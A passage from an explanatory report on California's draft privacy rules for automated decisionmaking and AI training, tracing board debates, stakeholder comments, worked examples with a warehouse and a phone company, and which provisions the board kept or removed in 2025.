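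Each worker would then get a pre-use notice, which could cover both uses. If the warehouse wanted to refuse opt-outs, it would have to name the exception it was relying on in the notice. It would not have to describe its tests or give their results. Staff had removed a requirement to disclose whether the business had evaluated the software for validity, reliability and fairness, and Gedye asked the board to restore it. Workers would learn from the exception's name that their employer claimed to have tested the software, but they could not judge from the notice whether the tests were any good.

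The warehouse would need the evaluation exception twice, once for the profiling and once for assigning shifts. One version covered software used "solely" to assess performance, and the other covered software used solely to assign work or pay. The warehouse's software does both, so read literally, neither version would cover it. Staff probably meant a business to test each use separately, since the draft's own example of a combined notice involved productivity software that also determined work and pay, but an employer would have wanted the rules to say so. If the badges also scored where workers went on their breaks, the warehouse would lose the exception for that profiling under either reading, and workers could opt out of it.

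A worker who lost her Tuesday shift could ask for her score and an explanation of how the software produced it. The warehouse would have up to 45 days to answer. Because it had used the software on her more than four times in a year, it could send a summary of the previous 12 months instead of an account of each decision. She might learn from the summary that she was slow on average, but not what had happened that week.

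If the warehouse used the same score to dismiss her, it could no longer rely on the evaluation exception. It would have to let workers opt out of that use or offer an appeal to a qualified human, unless it used the dismissal software only for security, fraud prevention or physical safety.

### Faces, voices and bad news

The draft used the term "physical or biological identification or profiling" for identifying or profiling people from their bodies, including their faces, voices and gestures. A business that used software to do this for a significant decision or for extensive profiling had to evaluate whether the software worked as intended and whether it discriminated, and then adopt safeguards. These requirements applied even if the business offered everyone an opt-out. The business could review a supplier's evaluation instead of doing its own.

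The draft's example was a company that uses software to detect emotion on customer service calls and judge its employees' performance. In Shaikh's example, the supplier of a facial-recognition system warns that poor enrollment photos cause false matches. A business that buys the system would have to consider that warning and use better photos.

Cameras that scored workers' gestures would trigger this duty, but the warehouse's badges would not, because they record a person's location and not what her body looks like.

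The draft also required businesses to notify people after some decisions that went against them. Within 15 business days, the business had to tell the person that it had used ADMT, that they could ask for an explanation and, if it offered appeals, how to appeal. It could include this in an email it was already sending, such as a dismissal notice. Shaikh said this notice would be most useful long after the pre-use notice. An employee might have clicked past the pre-use notice on her first day and lost her job three years later.

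At work and in education, the adverse-decision notice covered dismissal, demotion, suspension, pay cuts, expulsion and the denial of a credential. It did not cover people rejected for a job or for admission to a school. Those applicants could still ask for access, but only if they remembered the pre-use notice. The gap was strange because hiring was one of the staff's main examples of automated decisions at scale, and a person who applies to fifty employers is unlikely to remember which of them used software.

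Gedye thought the notice was too slow even for people who received it. She imagined a tenant-screening program wrongly linking her to the criminal record of someone with the same name. She would learn from the first notice, up to 15 business days later, that an algorithm had contributed to her rejection, but not why. She could then ask for the reason and wait up to another 45 days. Finding out about a simple mistake could take more than nine weeks, and she might lose several other apartments in that time. She wanted businesses to send the explanation with the rejection.

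### Were workers getting too much or too little?

Le thought the exceptions were already wide. He thought a company that used software to decide whether to hire or fire someone should at least have tested whether the software worked or let the person appeal to a human. Urban was skeptical about some of the exceptions and said the draft seemed to have "more loopholes than it did last time," but she wanted to see the public's comments before changing the exceptions.

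De la Torre agreed that workers needed protection. When Le compared California's approach with Colorado's, de la Torre pointed out that Colorado did not address profiling at work or in education, so aligning with it would not settle what California should do in those areas. Colorado's privacy law does not treat people as consumers when they act as employees or job applicants. De la Torre's point weakened Mactaggart's case for using Colorado as a model, at least for this part of the rules.

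Annette Bernhardt, who directed the technology and work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, told the board that California was the first and only place in the country where workers were starting to gain basic rights over their data. She accepted that opt-outs had to be feasible, but thought the "new vague and broad exceptions" could leave workers with no say over software that affected their livelihoods. Ivan Fernandez of the California Labor Federation, which represented 2.2 million union members, asked the board not to exempt the workplace. He warned that employers could use software to predict which workers were likely to organize.

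The draft gave some protection against that. The evaluation exception did not cover predicting workers' interest in a union, because that was not an assessment of performance. The employer also had to state its specific purpose in the notice. O'Neal, the nurses' representative, explained that unions use such notices to organize and to bargain over new technology. A notice could be useful to them even if few workers opted out.

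Minsu Longiaru of PowerSwitch Action, a network of community groups, said algorithms had fired app-based drivers and could push the pace of work high enough to cause accidents and stress. The draft treated dismissal fairly strictly. For software that set the pace of work, an employer had to check that it worked as intended and did not discriminate against protected classes, but software that sets a dangerous pace for everyone equally may pass both tests. The risk assessment was better suited to catching this problem, because the draft listed physical and psychological harms among those a business might consider, but it did not require the business to consider them. Longiaru also wanted businesses to be required to consult their workers, but the draft said only that they could.

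Business groups thought the rules unnecessary. Daylami said existing law already barred employers from using discriminatory AI tools, and she objected to opt-outs from software that was related to the job and met a business need. For hiring, pay and the assignment of work, the evaluation exception largely addressed these objections by requiring evidence in advance. Under discrimination law, by contrast, a rejected applicant usually has to suspect the software and then find a way to prove that it discriminated.

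### What survived in 2025

The July 2024 draft and the formal proposal that November kept all three parts of extensive profiling, but the board removed the category in 2025. Under the adopted rules, the notice, opt-out and access rights for ADMT apply only to significant decisions, and the rules state that advertising to someone is not one.

A business must still write a risk assessment for work and educational profiling, which means using automated processing to infer things such as ability, performance, health or behavior from systematic observation of its workers, students or applicants. The trigger for public profiling is narrower than before and now applies only when a business draws such inferences from a person's presence in a sensitive location, such as a hospital, a shelter, a place of worship or a union office. Behavioral advertising no longer triggers a risk assessment by itself,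 but a business that shares data for cross-site advertising still needs one and must still honor the older opt-out. A business that advertises using only its own records has neither duty on that ground.

The board also removed the notice after an adverse decision and the separate duty to test physical or biological profiling. It kept a version of the evaluation exception for hiring, admission, assigning work and setting pay. Under this exception, the software must work for the business's purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate, but an evaluation is no longer required. A careful employer would still evaluate the software, since it would otherwise have little evidence to justify refusing an opt-out.

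The warehouse workers' rights now depend on the supervisor's role in setting shifts. If the software sets them alone, workers are entitled to a notice, an explanation and, unless an exception applies, an opt-out. They lose all of these rights if the supervisor's part in the decision meets the test for human involvement. The warehouse must still write a risk assessment for tracking workers, but it does not have to show them the assessment.

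## The right to keep personal data out of AI training

A company can train software on people's data without using that software to make decisions about them. The duties for significant decisions and extensive profiling would not have applied to such a company, so the March 2024 draft covered training separately. One rule required a risk assessment, and another gave people a notice and a right to opt out. The two rules differed in the technology and uses they covered, but the board tended to discuss them as if they were the same.

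### Two lists

The California Privacy Protection Agency's March draft defined training as the process by which technology finds patterns in data, learns a sequence of steps, or "is taught to generate a desired output." The definition included adjusting a model's parameters, so it covered companies that adapt a model they have bought as well as those that build their own.

Both rules applied when a business used personal information to train technology "capable of being used" in certain ways:

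| | Risk assessment | Notice and opt-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology covered | ADMT or AI | ADMT only |
| Significant decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Establishing a person's identity | Yes | Yes |
| Physical or biological identification or profiling | Yes | Yes |
| Generating deepfakes | Yes | Yes |
| Operating generative models, such as large language models | Yes | No |

Anderson, one of the agency's lawyers, told the board about "four purposes," meaning those on the opt-out list. Generative models were only on the longer list.

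The draft defined artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce predictions, content, decisions or other results that can affect the physical or digital world. Anderson said staff had revised the wording to match the updated definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. An earlier version, CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations (Excerpts)*, relied less on inference and described "an engineered or machine-based system" designed to work with varying levels of autonomy. The new draft named language models and facial recognition as examples of systems that infer, which a payroll program applying a fixed tax table does not do in this sense.

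The draft rules defined a deepfake as synthetic or manipulated audio, images or video that showed a person doing or saying something they had not, and that someone presented as authentic without the person's knowledge and permission. Deepfakes fit awkwardly in the opt-out list because ADMT had to make a decision or substantially facilitate one, and a program that fakes a video of someone does neither. Read strictly, the opt-out for deepfake training would have covered almost nothing.

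### What "capable of" would have covered

The draft did not define "capable of." On its face, the phrase made a company's duties depend on what its model could do, regardless of how the company planned to use it. Abelon of the California Asian Chamber of Commerce and Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce complained in March that the rules would reach uses a business was not considering.

One reason to look beyond a company's plans for a model is that they can change after training, or the company can sell the model to someone with other plans. Under the draft, a business that sold such a model or otherwise let others use it had to explain in plain language any limits it had identified on the permitted use. If another business wanted the model for something that required a risk assessment, the supplier also had to provide the facts needed for that assessment.

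But a test based on capability excludes few general-purpose models. Almost any large language model can rank job applicants, though it may do so badly, and the draft did not say whether a model that did so badly would be covered. A test based on what the company intended, allowed or advertised would have dealt with resale without covering every general-purpose model.

### A phone company's language model

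Suppose a phone company trains a language model on customers' messages so that it can draft replies for the support staff.

A company training a large language model on its customers' personal information would clearly have to complete a risk assessment, because large language models are on the list of systems whose training requires one. Before training, the company would have to state a specific purpose ("to improve our services" would be too vague), identify the minimum personal information it needed, estimate how many customers were affected, and describe the possible harms and its safeguards. It would also have to record how it kept the data accurate and representative.

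It is harder to say whether the company would owe customers an opt-out. The model could be used to screen job applicants, which counts as a significant decision, so it is "capable of" a listed use. But the opt-out rule covered only automated decisionmaking technology, and software that drafts replies about phone bills does not obviously decide anything. A cautious company would probably have offered the opt-out anyway.

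The company's notice would then have to state the real purpose, which of the listed uses the model was capable of, and the kinds of personal information involved. A customer might read that a program for drafting replies could also make decisions about jobs or loans, which would be alarming and not very informative. The company would not have to explain how the model worked.

If a consumer opted out before training began, the company could not use her messages to train the model. If she opted out later, the company would have the usual 15 business days to stop processing her information with the model, and it could "neither use nor retain" what the model had already processed. It would also have to pass her request on to its contractors.

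The company could comply by deleting her messages from its training files, but the finished model would still carry whatever it had learned from them. The draft did not mention retraining or deleting a model, so the natural reading is that the company could keep it. But if the model could reproduce one of her messages, she could argue that the company was still retaining her information. That argument became stronger in September 2024, when California enacted AB 1008, under which personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. The California Privacy Protection Agency had listed a memo on the bill among the papers for its July meeting.

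None of the exceptions to the opt-out applied to training. This would have been a problem for a bank that used its customers' transactions to train a fraud detector that could close accounts. The bank could have refused opt-outs from the detector's use under the security exception, but it would have had to let anyone opt out of the training, including people who were defrauding it. The draft let a business reject fraudulent requests, but this did not cover genuine requests from people who had committed fraud.

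### Thinking with data and acting with data

De la Torre raised the training rule on March 8, after the long argument about scope. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript, she saw "a very clear difference between thinking with data and acting with data." Under this distinction, a company that trains a model is thinking with data, and no one is affected until it acts on the output. She argued that developers might build biased systems if people withheld their data. She added that Colorado had no such rule and that the distinction mattered for a state with so much innovation.

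Le had supported including training but said he was "not wedded to it." He thought people might want to keep their information out of a generative AI system for reasons of dignity, and he noted that such systems had leaked text from their training data. He said that removing one person's data would hardly change the dataset, but "it may mean a lot to you." He conceded that a model might become less accurate if millions of people opted out, especially if they came mostly from one demographic group, and he wanted public comment on this.

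Le defended the rule for reasons related to generative AI, which the opt-out list did not name. The rule would have covered a language model only if the model also counted as ADMT capable of one of the four listed uses.

The leaks are a good answer to de la Torre's distinction, at least for models that can repeat their training data. They also weaken Abelon and Daylami's claim that an opt-out would protect nobody's privacy because developers use data generically, for patterns and trends. Daylami made a better practical point, that developers do not usually identify individuals during training, so honoring opt-outs would require them to process more personal data. This would matter little to the phone company, which already files messages by account, but a developer with a lot of unsorted text would have to work out who wrote what.

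Opt-outs can bias a model if some groups opt out at higher rates than others. If the phone company has 100,000 customers, 5,000 of whom write in Vietnamese, and a tenth of each group opts out, the Vietnamese speakers' share stays at 5 percent. But if 60 percent of the Vietnamese speakers opt out and only 5 percent of everyone else, the Vietnamese speakers' share falls to about 2 percent, and the model has only 2,000 of them to learn from. It will probably draft worse replies in Vietnamese. Abelon's concern for small businesses makes sense for the same reason, since losing the data of 50 customers would affect a company with 500 much more than the phone company.

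In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues tested a related question by training language models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. Excluding those pages barely affected the models' general knowledge, but the models did worse in specialized areas such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing. This supports Le on both points, since scattered removals did little harm and concentrated ones did more. But websites had opted out, not individual customers, and the experiment did not measure bias against demographic groups.

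More data would not always reduce bias, either. If an employer has favored men for years, a model trained on its complete hiring record will also favor men. The draft's risk assessment was better suited than an opt-out to finding this problem, because it made the business examine the quality of its data.

Two people who spoke for artists thought the rule offered too little. Karla Ortiz, an artist who was suing Stability AI, said that generative models had been built on almost all of her work without her consent. She called opting out "a ridiculous standard" because she would have to do it for hundreds of models and again whenever a company updated one. Deana Igelsrud of the Concept Art Association asked the board to extend the opt-out to artistic works and intellectual property.

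The draft would have done little for Ortiz, whose complaint was closer to copyright than to privacy, even if the opt-out had been easy to use. The CCPA excludes much of the information that people lawfully make public, and that exclusion would probably cover most of the art on an artist's website.

The opt-out also had a weaker legal basis than the risk assessment. Paragraph (a)(16) of the statute authorizes opt-out rules for businesses' "use" of ADMT. Staff called training a "training use," but a company that is still training a model has not yet used it to decide anything. Paragraph (a)(15), the basis for risk assessments, covers risky processing, which can clearly include training.

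### The governor's order and his later letter

De la Torre also worried about Governor Newsom's September 2023 executive order on generative AI. Edwin Lombard, who worked with African American chambers of commerce, told the board that those groups had written in December that the agency's "premature AI regulations" went against the order and bypassed the legislature.

De la Torre asked Laird for an analysis supporting his view that the order and the drafts were consistent, but he did not produce one. Le also saw no direct conflict but agreed that the board should ask whether the rules would harm innovation. De la Torre compared the order to President Biden's order on AI, which was also directed at government but, in her view, showed what the administration would want from a wider law.

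Soltani, the executive director, said staff had talked to the governor's office before the order came out and had since spoken several times with the state agencies implementing it. He also argued that, although the statute required the agency to consider innovation, its first purpose was to protect consumers' privacy.

Laird and Le were right about the law, since an order to state agencies about their own use of AI does not limit what voters told the CPPA to regulate. But de la Torre was right to want the governor's opinion early, because when it came, in April 2025, it was unfavorable. Newsom wrote to the board that the proposed rules could have unintended consequences and impose substantial costs on the state's technology industry, and he urged it to stay within the mandate of Proposition 24. The board had already begun to discuss narrowing the rules, and his letter added pressure to do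 so.

### From capability to intent

The July 2024 draft kept both training rules. DataGuidance's *California* (2024) reported that the draft included definitions of AI to guide how the CCPA would apply to training on personal information. Snell, Hegel and colleagues (2024) found that the July meeting focused much more on ADMT and AI than earlier meetings. The board still left the training rules in place, and they went into the formal proposal that November.

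In its formal comment, CalChamber (2025) objected that the proposal conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. The training opt-out was vulnerable to this kind of objection because it had no security exception, whereas the CCPA lets a business refuse to delete information that it reasonably needs for security. The opt-out would have made the bank in the earlier example stop retaining a customer's transactions once it had trained its fraud detector on them.

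In 2025 the board removed the training opt-out, the definition of AI, and the triggers for deepfakes and generative models. It kept a narrower rule that requires a business to do a risk assessment if it intends to use personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions. The rule also covers training facial recognition, emotion recognition, or other technology that verifies people's identity, or that identifies or profiles them from their bodies. "Intends" includes allowing others to use the data for such training, or advertising that use, so a company cannot avoid the rule just by leaving the training to its customers.

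The phone company would no longer have to conduct an assessment merely because it trained a language model. It might still have to conduct one if the messages contained sensitive information, such as details of customers' health.

Its customers are also still protected by the agency's existing regulations, which limit what a business may do with data it has already collected. Lisa Kim, a senior lawyer at the agency, explained on March 8 that consumers must reasonably expect the new use, the use must be compatible with their expectations, or the business must get their consent. Drafting replies to customers would probably pass. Training a model to screen borrowers for a bank probably would not, so the company would need to ask first. For that use, the older rule is stronger than the abandoned opt-out, because a customer who says nothing has not consented. But the company itself judges whether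 a new use requires consent.
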